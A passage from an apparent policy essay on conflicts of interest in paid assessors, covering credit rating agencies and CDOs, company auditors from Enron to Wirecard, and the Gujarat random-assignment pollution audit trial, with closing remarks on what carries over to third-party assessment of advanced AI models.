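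The agency approved a larger AAA tranche than the model supported in 84% of the deals where the two differed. The average adjustment added about 12 percentage points of the whole deal, and the weakest deals got the largest adjustments. In the fifth of CDOs for which the model supported the least AAA, it supported 42.6% on average and the agency approved 69.4%. In the fifth for which it supported the most, the average adjustment was close to zero. As a result, CDOs with quite different pools ended up with AAA tranches of similar size.

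Judgement can improve on a model, and the agencies had always said that their committees would consider matters such as the quality of a CDO's manager and legal documents. Griffin and Tang therefore checked whether the manager's experience, insurance or other investor protections explained the adjustments, and found that they did not. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later, which should not have happened if the committees had been correcting the model's mistakes. Griffin and Tang (2012) report the same pattern in the published version.

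The agency also departed, less visibly, from its own standard. Only 1.4% of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007 met its stated AAA limit on default probability, and most met only the AA limit. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed its model and its standards, the tranches it rated AAA would have averaged BBB. At market prices the difference was worth about $94 million per CDO, or $86 billion across the sample.

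This shows that the agency was lenient, but not why. Some committee members may have sincerely believed that the model was too strict on deals that resembled earlier successes. SEC investigators searched more than two million of the agencies' emails and found only a few embarrassing ones. In the best known, an analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

### The effect of competition

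Politicians often proposed more competition to fix bad ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested that idea on the corporate bond market, where Fitch grew from a minor agency into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare how Moody's and S&P behaved under more and less competition.

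Where Fitch gained market share, the older agencies' ratings rose. A typical increase in Fitch's share went with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five, or one in nine after adjusting for each company's finances. The ratings also became less informative about the risk of default. Companies that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

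Becker and Milbourn attribute this to reputation. In Strausz's model, a certifier stays honest to protect its future profits. A new rival takes some of those profits whether or not the certifier is honest, so the certifier gains less by staying honest.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) challenge this result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They argue that Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that differed in ways the data do not record. After adjusting for such differences, they find no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. Becker and Milbourn had partly anticipated this objection. They found that Fitch's growth did not follow booms in borrowing, and that accounting figures predicted defaults as well where Fitch was strong as elsewhere, which suggests that defaults there were not unusually hard to foresee.

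Competition also has different effects in different markets. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that, from 2000 to 2016, S&P and Moody's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. Becker and Milbourn themselves cite a study of insurance companies' ratings in which a second agency's arrival improved the information. The evidence shows that competition does not reliably make paid assessors more accurate, but it is too mixed to show that competition always makes them worse.

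### Assessor shopping

Competition can distort published ratings even if it corrupts no assessor, because clients can seek opinions from several assessors and use the most favourable, a practice called assessor shopping. The economists Skreta and Veldkamp modelled this in 2009 and showed that the ratings investors see can be too high even if every agency issues an unbiased forecast.

Suppose three agencies independently estimate an asset's quality. Each is right on average, and their errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The highest of the three estimates exceeds the truth on average by

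3σ / (2√π) ≈ 0.85σ

With two agencies the excess is about 0.56σ, and with five it is about 1.16σ.

Suppose a mortgage pool would lose 20% of its value in a severe downturn, so a AAA tranche should make up at most 80% of it. Three honest agencies each estimate this loss, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The lowest of the three estimates is about 15.8% on average, which would support a AAA tranche of 84%. The bank hires the agency that gave the lowest estimate, and investors never hear from the other two.

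Shopping also makes it easier to pass a fixed threshold. If a security falls one standard deviation short of the AAA threshold, a single honest agency will wrongly pass it about 16% of the time, and at least one of three will wrongly pass it about 40% of the time.

Penalties for lying would not help, since every agency in these examples is honest. Investors could correct for the bias if they knew how many opinions the issuer had sought. If they could see all three opinions, they could take the average, which has no bias and a smaller error than any single estimate.

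The size of the bias depends on how much the agencies disagree. They usually give similar grades to an ordinary bond from a well-known company, so its issuer gains little by shopping for ratings. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that this is why the issuer-pays model seemed to work for decades. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, and upgrades were more common than downgrades until shortly before the crisis. As securities became more complex, the agencies' honest opinions differed more, and shopping became more profitable.

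Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for signs of ratings shopping in CDOs built from asset-backed securities. If an issuer had discarded unfavourable opinions, its tranches should more often carry a rating from only one agency. Ichimura (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, summarises their finding that, by January 2008, tranches with a single rating were more likely to have been downgraded and their downgrades were more severe, especially if the agency was S&P. This suggests shopping, but tranches with one rating may have been riskier for other reasons, and there is little public record of discarded opinions.

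### Bad models and better corporate ratings

The agencies' main defence was that they had made the same mistake as everybody else. Deven Sharma, then president of S&P, told Congress in October 2008 that virtually no one, including homeowners, banks, regulators and investors, had anticipated what was happening. There is some truth in this. The newer kinds of high-risk mortgage had no record from a period of falling house prices, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations listed poor models among the causes of the failure. Banks such as Citigroup and Merrill Lynch, which had strong reason to want accurate estimates of the risk, lost tens of billions of dollars on the securities.

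Shopping also explains less when the agencies make the same mistakes. If three quarters of the variance in their errors comes from shared data and assumptions, the average gain from picking the most favorable of three opinions is 0.42 standard deviations, compared with 0.85 if their errors were independent. Asking more agencies would not remove or reveal the error they share.

The defence that the agencies made an honest mistake with poor models is weaker for the last years of the boom. According to the Senate subcommittee, analysts at both Moody's and S&P knew that lending standards were slipping. Internal emails showed that staff knew their ratings would not "hold" and delayed tougher criteria to protect market share. When the agencies revised their models to reflect riskier mortgages, they often failed to apply the new versions to securities they had already rated.

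Ordinary corporate ratings held up much better than ratings of mortgage securities, although issuers paid for both. Between 1920 and 2008, about 88% of AAA corporate bonds kept that rating over any one year. Among CDOs, 78.6% of the AAA tranches built from asset-backed securities had lost that rating by July 2009, compared with 30% of those built from company loans. These differences suggest that payment by issuers is not enough on its own to make ratings unreliable.

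The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) uses a related argument to defend the issuer-pays model. It finds that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years, so the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order. A correct ranking helps an investor choose between two bonds, but it doesn't show how safe either one is. A bank that sets aside capital according to the grade needs AAA to mean the same level of safety everywhere.

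Moody's and S&P have a policy of rating essentially all corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States. If a company refuses to pay, they use its published accounts, so it can't suppress a rating it dislikes. But the issuer of a mortgage security or CDO could suppress a rating, because the agency needed information that only the issuer had.

### Why a few large clients strained reputation

The rating agencies depended on the investment banks that arranged mortgage deals. A bank could return with another deal within weeks, whereas a manufacturer may issue bonds only every few years and accounts for a tiny share of an agency's income. S&P's minimum fee for rating a corporate bond issue was $67,500 in 2008. Fees reached $135,000 for a mortgage security and $750,000 for a collateralized debt obligation (CDO).

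Suppose a bank brings an agency 40 CDOs a year and pays $500,000 for each rating. A strict rating on one CDO puts the full $20 million a year at risk, rather than $500,000, so g in the honesty condition is the value of the whole relationship. If the agency expects the relationship to last three more years, g is $60 million. If it also expects a lenient rating to have a 5% chance of being exposed, the loss from exposure would have to exceed $1.2 billion to keep the agency honest.

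Rapid growth gave the agencies a stronger temptation to be lenient. The three agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, according to an opening statement at a hearing of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Becker and Milbourn point out that during a temporary boom, current profits from leniency are large relative to the future profits that a good reputation protects. An agency that suspected the mortgage market would soon shrink therefore had less reason to protect its reputation there. This fits the finding by Mathis and colleagues that reputation fails to restrain an agency when too much of its income comes from complex products.

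Few outsiders could expose a lenient rating early. The Senate subcommittee noted that the law barred the SEC from overseeing the substance of the agencies' models. Frank Raiter, who headed S&P's residential mortgage ratings until 2005, lists the lack of SEC oversight first among the reasons for the failure (*Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter*, 2010).

### Attempts at reform

S&P and Moody's settled federal and state lawsuits over the ratings, but only years after collecting their fees. Penalties that come so late deter less, particularly when the managers who approved the ratings may have left.

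The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American law passed in response to the crisis, left the issuer-pays model in place. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the act had done little to change the conflict of interest. The Senate subcommittee wanted the SEC to rank the agencies by accuracy, which would reward good work. But a ranking takes years to become reliable when assessors are predicting rare events, and an issuer may prefer the lowest-ranked agency.

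Senator Al Franken proposed a more radical change while Congress was debating the law. A board under the SEC, rather than the issuer, would have chosen the agency that gave each new structured security its first rating. The issuer would still have paid for the rating. Congress instead asked the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC did not adopt it.

Assignment would have addressed two of the problems. An agency gains little from leniency if it can't lose the client by being strict, and a rating from one agency picked in advance has no shopping bias. If the issuer then bought a second, more flattering rating, investors could compare it with the assigned one. But the board would have needed to judge which agencies were competent, and if it guaranteed every agency a share of the work, none would have had much reason to improve. Assignment also wouldn't have supplied the missing data on falling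 house prices. Random assignment has been tried elsewhere, among pollution auditors in Gujarat.

Returning to the investor-pays model would remove the issuer's influence, but investors can want inflated ratings too. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, finds that Egan-Jones, an agency that charges investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. An insurer or pension fund that must hold less capital against highly rated bonds benefits when a high-yield bond gets a high rating. The Senate subcommittee likewise found that rules requiring some institutions to hold highly rated assets put pressure on agencies to inflate their ratings.

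American life insurers can face this temptation with private ratings, which an agency discloses to the parties to a deal and their regulators but not to the public. The borrower wants a high rating because it makes the loan cheaper, and the insurer wants one because it reduces the capital it must hold. Policyholders need the rating to be accurate but can't see it, and other investors and agencies can't easily challenge it, so the regulator has to do most of the checking.

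## Company auditors before and after Enron

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on whether they fairly present its finances. The auditor promises "reasonable assurance", meaning high but not complete confidence, that the accounts contain no error or fraud large enough to matter to an investor. It tests samples because it cannot check every transaction. It also asks banks to confirm the company's balances, watches staff count stock and challenges estimates such as how many customers will never pay. At most large American companies, the auditor also gives an opinion on internal control over financial reporting, the company's procedures for catching errors before they reach the accounts.

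A company pays for its own audit, as it does for its credit rating. Before 2002, its managers usually chose the auditor too, although investors relied on the auditor's opinion.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

In 2000 the Houston energy trader Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work. Enron's chief accounting officer was a former Andersen employee.

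Enron kept debts and losses out of its accounts by moving them into partnerships that it treated as independent. Accounting rules at the time allowed this if outsiders controlled a partnership and supplied at least 3% of its capital, but some of Enron's partnerships did not qualify. In November 2001, Enron corrected its accounts, reducing its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by nearly $600 million. It filed for bankruptcy the next month.

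Andersen had seen some of the danger. In February 2001 a group of its partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to do so. According to an internal memo, they talked about Enron's aggressive accounting, its dealings with the partnerships, and the possibility that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year.

Enron supplied less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so by DeAngelo's argument, the risk of losing its other clients' fees should have kept Andersen honest. But the Houston partners who served Enron depended on it for much of their income and standing, while the loss from a scandal would be spread across the whole firm. Clients left after the scandal, and in 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed.

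It is less clear how much the consulting fees mattered, since the audit fee alone gave auditors a reason to keep a client. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied financially distressed American companies and found that those paying their auditors more for other services were no less likely to receive a warning that they might fail.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. It made five main changes to the relationship between auditors and their clients:

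- An auditor may not keep an audit client's books, design its financial information systems, value its assets or run its internal audit. It may still do tax work if the client's audit committee approves in advance.
- The audit committee, made up of directors who are independent of management, hires, pays and oversees the auditor.
- The partner who leads the audit and the partner who reviews it must hand over to others after five years, though the firm can stay.
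- A firm may not audit a company if one of the company's top executives or accountants worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year.
- A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them. Fees on public companies pay for it.

The limits on consulting, hiring and tenure give auditors more reason to be honest, because they reduce what an auditor can gain by pleasing managers. Inspectors also recheck auditors' work, which raises the chance that a dishonest auditor will be exposed. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

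### Which changes worked

The act applied to every auditor of an American listed company at about the same time, so researchers had no obvious comparison group. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found one among the auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. These auditors must register with the PCAOB, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not.

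The auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern opinions, which warn that a company may not survive the coming year, and reported serious weaknesses in internal control more often. Their clients were also less likely to use accounting choices to make profits look better. Before inspections began, these auditors had not differed from those in countries whose governments blocked inspectors, which makes it less likely that the blocked countries just had worse auditors. The effect appeared even in countries that already had their own audit regulator.

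One of these measures, the going-concern opinion, is doubtful. *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* (Aobdia) uses the PCAOB's inspection data and finds more deficiencies in audits with going-concern opinions than in those without. Some auditors may use the warning as a disclaimer in place of thorough work. The results on internal control have better support. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) finds that after inspectors criticised more internal control audits, auditors issued more adverse opinions, the opinions were justified, and audit fees rose.

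Inspectors attribute much of their influence to publicity. Hanlon and Shroff surveyed 170 inspectors in 20 countries for *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*. 80% agreed that auditors respond to inspections to avoid criticism in a report, and 74% that they do so to avoid fines and other enforcement. Inspectors have an interest in believing that their work matters, but they also described ways that auditors get around inspections. Only 8% said that auditors never "fix" closed files before an inspection. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after some of its staff obtained the PCAOB's confidential lists of audits due for inspection and revised the files.

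Other studies find weaker evidence that inspection improves audits. Zhang and Gunny, in *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, conclude that reports on the annually inspected firms do not distinguish good audits from bad. *Establishment of National Public Audit Oversight Boards* (Vanstraelen and colleagues, 2026) examines the creation of these boards worldwide over 20 years and finds some evidence of better audits, but the result depends on the measure of quality and the research design. Inspection probably helps, but nobody has a firm estimate of how much.

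The evidence on rotating audit partners is mixed. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) used Chinese records of the corrections that auditors made to clients' draft accounts. Auditors made more corrections in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first, as one would expect if partners are more careful when a colleague is about to see their work. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) used PCAOB data on American audits and found no decline in quality over a partner's term and little benefit from the new partner's fresh look.

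### The latest inspection results

The PCAOB's headline measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that the auditor signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the rates that the PCAOB published in August 2026.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
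|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

An audit can be deficient even when the accounts are right. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) found deficiencies in three of 64 audits but no incorrect audit opinions. In one of the three, Deloitte had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that a consumer goods company used to record revenue in some of its businesses. The prices may have been accurate, but Deloitte did not have enough evidence to conclude that they were.

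The rates do not describe audits in general. Inspectors chose 48 of the 64 Deloitte audits because they looked risky and only 12 at random, and reviewed only part of each one. The PCAOB warns against comparing firms or years, because the mix of audits inspected changes.

EY attributes the sudden fall in 2025 to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, but George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, suspects that the board's inspections became more lenient. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%, and that random variation had a 1 in 14,000 chance of producing so large a fall. Firms can contest draft findings before the board, and then before the SEC, which oversees the board and has recently replaced all but one of its members.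 Kramer admits that he is speculating, because the law keeps these disputes secret, which also prevents outsiders from ruling out his explanation.

The PCAOB still operates, but with less money. It approved a budget of $362.1 million for 2026, about 9% less than the year before, and *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports a further cut that awaits the SEC's approval. The Cato Institute's *Reforming PCAOB* calls the board too expensive, citing a 40% rise in its budget between 2022 and 2025. Penalties fell by half in 2025, to around $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). In June 2026 the board proposed dropping a rule adopted in 2024 that requires the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls.

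In its new five-year plan, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) promises to detect poor audits faster, but it directs enforcement towards misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. It has set up five specialist teams for investigations (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). Focusing on proven damage saves money, but it may leave careless audits unpunished until they cause losses.

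### How auditors come to believe what suits the client

Andersen's auditors may have believed much of what they signed. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, and calls this process "moral seduction".

An auditor can come to approve misleading accounts without ever deciding to lie. The process begins with questions that have more than one defensible answer, such as how much a ten-year energy contract is worth today. An auditor who wants to keep the client looks hard for flaws in the evidence against the client's figure and readily accepts the evidence for it. The first concession is small, but a year later, rejecting the same accounting treatment would mean admitting that last year's opinion was wrong, so the auditor accepts it again,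 perhaps with a slightly bolder estimate.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people who slant a judgement know that they are doing so. Participants attached to one side in the sale of a fictional company gave public valuations that favoured that side. They also gave private valuations, with a clear incentive to be objective, and these were biased too. This suggests that the participants believed their private valuations, because someone who had knowingly exaggerated for a client should have stopped when given a reason to be objective.

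Professional auditors show a similar bias. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes a study in which 139 auditors at a large accounting firm judged five ambiguous cases. They were about 30% more likely to find that a company's accounts complied with the rules when they imagined being hired by that company than when they imagined being hired by another firm that did business with it. The auditors had no real relationship with the company and no money changed hands, so years of working with a real client might have a stronger effect. But the experiment also left out the reviewers, written standards and possible inspections involved in a real audit.

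Penalties deter fraud because the person committing it knows there is something to expose. A biased auditor also weighs the penalty, but underestimates the chance that the accounts are wrong. Suppose an impartial reader of the file would see a 20% chance that the accounts are seriously wrong, half of such errors are discovered, and each discovered error costs the auditor $100 million. The expected penalty for approving the accounts is $10 million, which outweighs the value of a $5 million client. If the auditor sincerely puts the chance of error at 2%, the expected penalty appears to be only $1 million, and the actual penalty would have to be more than five times as large to change the decision.

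There is evidence that people cannot control their biases even when they try, according to Management And Accounting Web's summary of the 2002 article. Penalties can still help indirectly, by giving audit firms a reason to collect more evidence and pay for a second review. But removing the auditor's wish to please the client should work better. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore proposed fixed contracts during which the client could not dismiss the auditor.

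The accounting researcher Mark Nelson was not persuaded and wanted more data before any overhaul. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform. Nelson had a point about the size of the effect, since a laboratory bias of 30% doesn't show how many real accounts are wrong.

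### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after its auditor, EY, could not confirm €1.9 billion that was supposed to be in bank accounts in the Philippines. The money probably never existed. EY had audited Wirecard for about a decade and had approved its accounts through 2018.

Sarbanes-Oxley did not apply to Wirecard, but European law had similar rules that limited consulting for audit clients, required partners to rotate and subjected auditors to public inspection. These rules did not prevent a failure at one of the most basic steps in an audit, confirming a client's cash with its bank. The Financial Times reported that between 2016 and 2018 Wirecard's auditor, EY, did not get confirmation directly from a Singapore bank that supposedly held large sums for the company, and relied on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard itself.

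Journalists and short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, had questioned Wirecard's accounts for years. They gained from finding a fraud, whereas EY, the company's auditor, stood to lose a client. Germany's financial regulator responded in 2019 by temporarily banning short sales of Wirecard shares and filing a criminal complaint against Financial Times journalists. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients in Germany for two years.

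A better inspector might have noticed that the bank confirmations came from the wrong source, but could easily have missed the fraud itself, because a good forgery that deceives the auditor can deceive the inspector too. The PCAOB points out that its inspectors see only the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures, not the company's books or managers.

### Why audits can be useful although the client pays

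Companies still pay their auditors and can replace them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* traces many of the profession's difficulties to this arrangement. Yet investors rely on audited accounts, and Gipper and Leuz find that share prices responded more strongly to unexpected earnings once PCAOB inspections began, a sign that investors trusted the figures more. One could conclude that payment by the client is harmless and that AI developers may as well pay their assessors too.

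But company auditors work under other constraints. Shared accounting standards settle many questions in advance, so clients have less room to argue for a convenient answer and other accountants can recognize an auditor's mistakes. Many of the predictions in a company's accounts, such as whether customers will pay, can also be checked within a year or two. Inspectors review a sample of the audit files. Investors can sue, and if a company has to correct its accounts, the correction gives them much of the evidence they need.

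These protections also depend on each other. *PCAOB Inspections and Auditor Liability* (Grenier, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) finds that a clean inspection of a disputed audit can help the auditor's defence in court. A lenient inspector may therefore make a bad audit both less likely to be exposed and easier to defend if it is.

Unlike company auditors, assessors of advanced AI have no agreed standard for how much evidence is needed to judge a model safe enough to release, no inspector who routinely rereads their files, and almost no history of lawsuits over wrong verdicts. An AI audit law that borrowed only the cooling-off periods and the limits on consulting would reduce what an assessor gains from a false verdict but barely change the chance of being caught.

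## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: an experiment in changing who pays

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act left American companies paying their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, that gives some evidence of what happens when companies don't. The researchers no longer let a random half of the factories in the trial choose or pay their auditors, and had engineers repeat some of the auditors' measurements.

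### The ordinary system

In 1995 farmers sued Gujarat's government for failing to stop the dumping of industrial waste and sewage into an irrigation canal. The state's High Court responded by ordering heavily polluting plants to undergo outside audits, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped fund the trial. These audits were in addition to inspections by the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

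Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

The system already had safeguards like those that governments impose on company auditors. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed false readings. Even so, people at the regulator, the audit firms and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

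Audit prices suggested that at least some auditors were probably reporting readings they had never taken. Plants under the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees.

### The four changes

The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, for the audit years 2009 and 2010. The control group of 240 plants kept the ordinary audit system, and the other 233 got a new one.

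The researchers assigned each plant in the treatment group an auditor at random from the certified firms that had volunteered, and the plant had to accept it. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the average cost of a proper audit and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then checked a random 20% of the readings by visiting unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measuring the same pollutants at the same places. The colleges audited only a different class of plants, so they did not compete with the firms they checked.

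In the second year the researchers also began to pay for accuracy. They scored each auditor on the average difference between its readings and the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

In terms of the honesty condition, assigning auditors and fixing their pay reduced what they could gain from a false report, back-checks made exposure more likely, and the bonus gave them more to lose if exposed.

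### How the researchers knew the true readings

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at some control plants. The auditors there did not know this might happen, and the results affected neither their pay nor the board's decisions. The researchers could therefore compare an auditor's figure with an independent one for the same pollutant at the same plant, under both systems.

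Day-to-day variation in pollution can make two honest readings differ, but it should make the auditor's figure too high about as often as too low. A more serious complication is that plants knew the audit date in advance and could run their filters harder that day. This may explain part of the difference between the audits and the back-checks, but a plant would struggle to bring its emissions to just below the limit repeatedly.

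The auditors' readings clustered just under the legal limit, which was 150 milligrams of suspended particles per cubic metre of chimney gas. In the control group, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while the back-checks found 59%. The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the back-checks found, perhaps because inventing a figure slightly under the limit was cheaper than measuring a clean plant.

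### What the new system changed

Across eight air and water pollutants, 56% of back-check readings at control plants were within the limits, compared with about 85% of the readings auditors reported. The new system cut this 29-point gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, and the treatment group's readings for suspended particles still clustered below the limit, though much less than before.

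Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at treatment plants than at control plants. This difference can't be due to more honest or more skilful firms joining the new system, because the same firms worked under both. It can't be due to the firms' higher total income either, because they could have spent that on better work at all their plants. The firms most likely responded to the incentives at each plant. Duflo and colleagues also measured the same firms' accuracy directly against the back-checks. That estimate pointed the same way, but it relied on far fewer readings and was too imprecise to rule out chance.

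The moral seduction of company auditors produces sincere bias, which is a different problem from knowingly reporting an invented reading. Back-checks might do less to prevent that bias.

Plants also polluted less once their auditors reported more truthfully. In a survey of 408 of the plants about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution was not statistically significant. Because a few control plants were extremely dirty, capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halved the estimated reduction. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own research network, describes the result as a 28% cut in emissions of air and water pollutants, which makes it sound more uniform than it was.

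The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. This fits the way the board punished violations. It threatened closure or ordered the electricity cut off in under 10% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% of cases where they found more than ten times the limit. The worst polluters therefore had far more to fear from a truthful report than plants slightly over the limit did.

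Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Which part of the package worked

The researchers introduced assignment, central payment and back-checks together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. They also expected some of the measures to fail on their own. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor known to be lenient would win more work even with back-checks. An auditor who was paid more but never checked could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings.

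The bonus started a year later, which gives some indication of its separate effect. Reported pollution at treatment plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began, while reports from control plants stayed roughly flat. But at the start of that year the researchers also reassigned auditors and used their first-year readings to show them how the accuracy score worked. Seeing their figures compared with the back-checks may have made auditors more careful even without a bonus.

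The bonus was probably too small to make doing an honest audit more profitable than skipping the work. Duflo and colleagues estimate that travelling to a plant, taking the samples and analysing them cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees. An auditor who skipped this work would lose at most 17,500 rupees per audit, by falling from the highest rate of pay to the lowest. Auditors may also have done the work because they feared being excluded from the scheme or losing their certification. They had reported higher readings at plants in the treatment group from the start of the first year, before there was any bonus.

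This calculation shows that an assessor on a fixed fee can gain by doing less work, even if the client has no influence. Random assignment does not prevent this.

Weaker evidence suggests that back-checks had an effect of their own. During the final round of measurements, audit firms that had recently had a control plant back-checked reported more accurately at other control plants. The firms may have realised that colleges could now check any plant.

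### What happened to the scheme

The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012. Because the audit scheme was based on a court order, they also needed the High Court's consent, which they did not get until 2015. Since then the board's software has assigned auditors, so neither officials nor auditors can choose who audits a plant. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed rate.

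As of 2019, 3ie reported, the board had not started the back-checks, although J-PAL presents the tested reforms as now in force across the state. Officials read the audit reports but did not send anyone to repeat the measurements. No official explained why, but 3ie suggests the cause may have been a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. Staff were scarce. Between 2008 and 2020 the total number of permits the board had granted rose from about 21,000 to 73,500, yet in 2018 the state government abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts.

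Those staffing figures come from *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by India's national public auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG). The chapter also reviews 26 environmental audit reports from 2017 to 2019 and finds that some air readings did not match the board's own inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. The measurements may come from different days, so the mismatches do not prove that auditors lied. CAG was more concerned that most of the reports did not calculate a plant's total emissions and that none were available to the public. It concluded that these failings defeated the scheme's purpose. The 26 plants included refineries and power stations, whereas the trial covered small and medium-sized plants, so the review can't show whether the trial's gains lasted.

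Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar schemes but continued to let plants certify their own compliance. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) then adopted random assignment nationwide in its Environment Audit Rules. The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines and do not require anyone to repeat some of the auditors' measurements. Government inspectors can still visit, and their findings normally prevail over an auditor's. Another clause allows auditors to take on audits assigned by a project's owner, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment.

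### What carries over to AI

Random assignment and central payment don't depend on what the assessor measures, so AI regulators could copy them fairly easily. A central clearinghouse, one of the designs proposed for AI, could choose each developer's assessor and pay it from a common fund. But random assignment works best when assessors are interchangeable. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, all certified to take the same standard readings. Few organisations can assess the most advanced AI models, and each may need months to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where getting to know a client is costly.

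Back-checks are more promising for dangerous capabilities than for tendencies to misbehave. In one respect a model is easier to remeasure than a chimney, because the developer can keep an exact copy of what was tested. A second team could give that copy the same hacking tasks as the first. If the model succeeds at tasks the first team reported it couldn't do, the first report was wrong, but the first team may only have been worse at getting the model to do its best. To tell lack of skill from dishonesty, the checkers would need the first team's full records so they could rerun its tests exactly.

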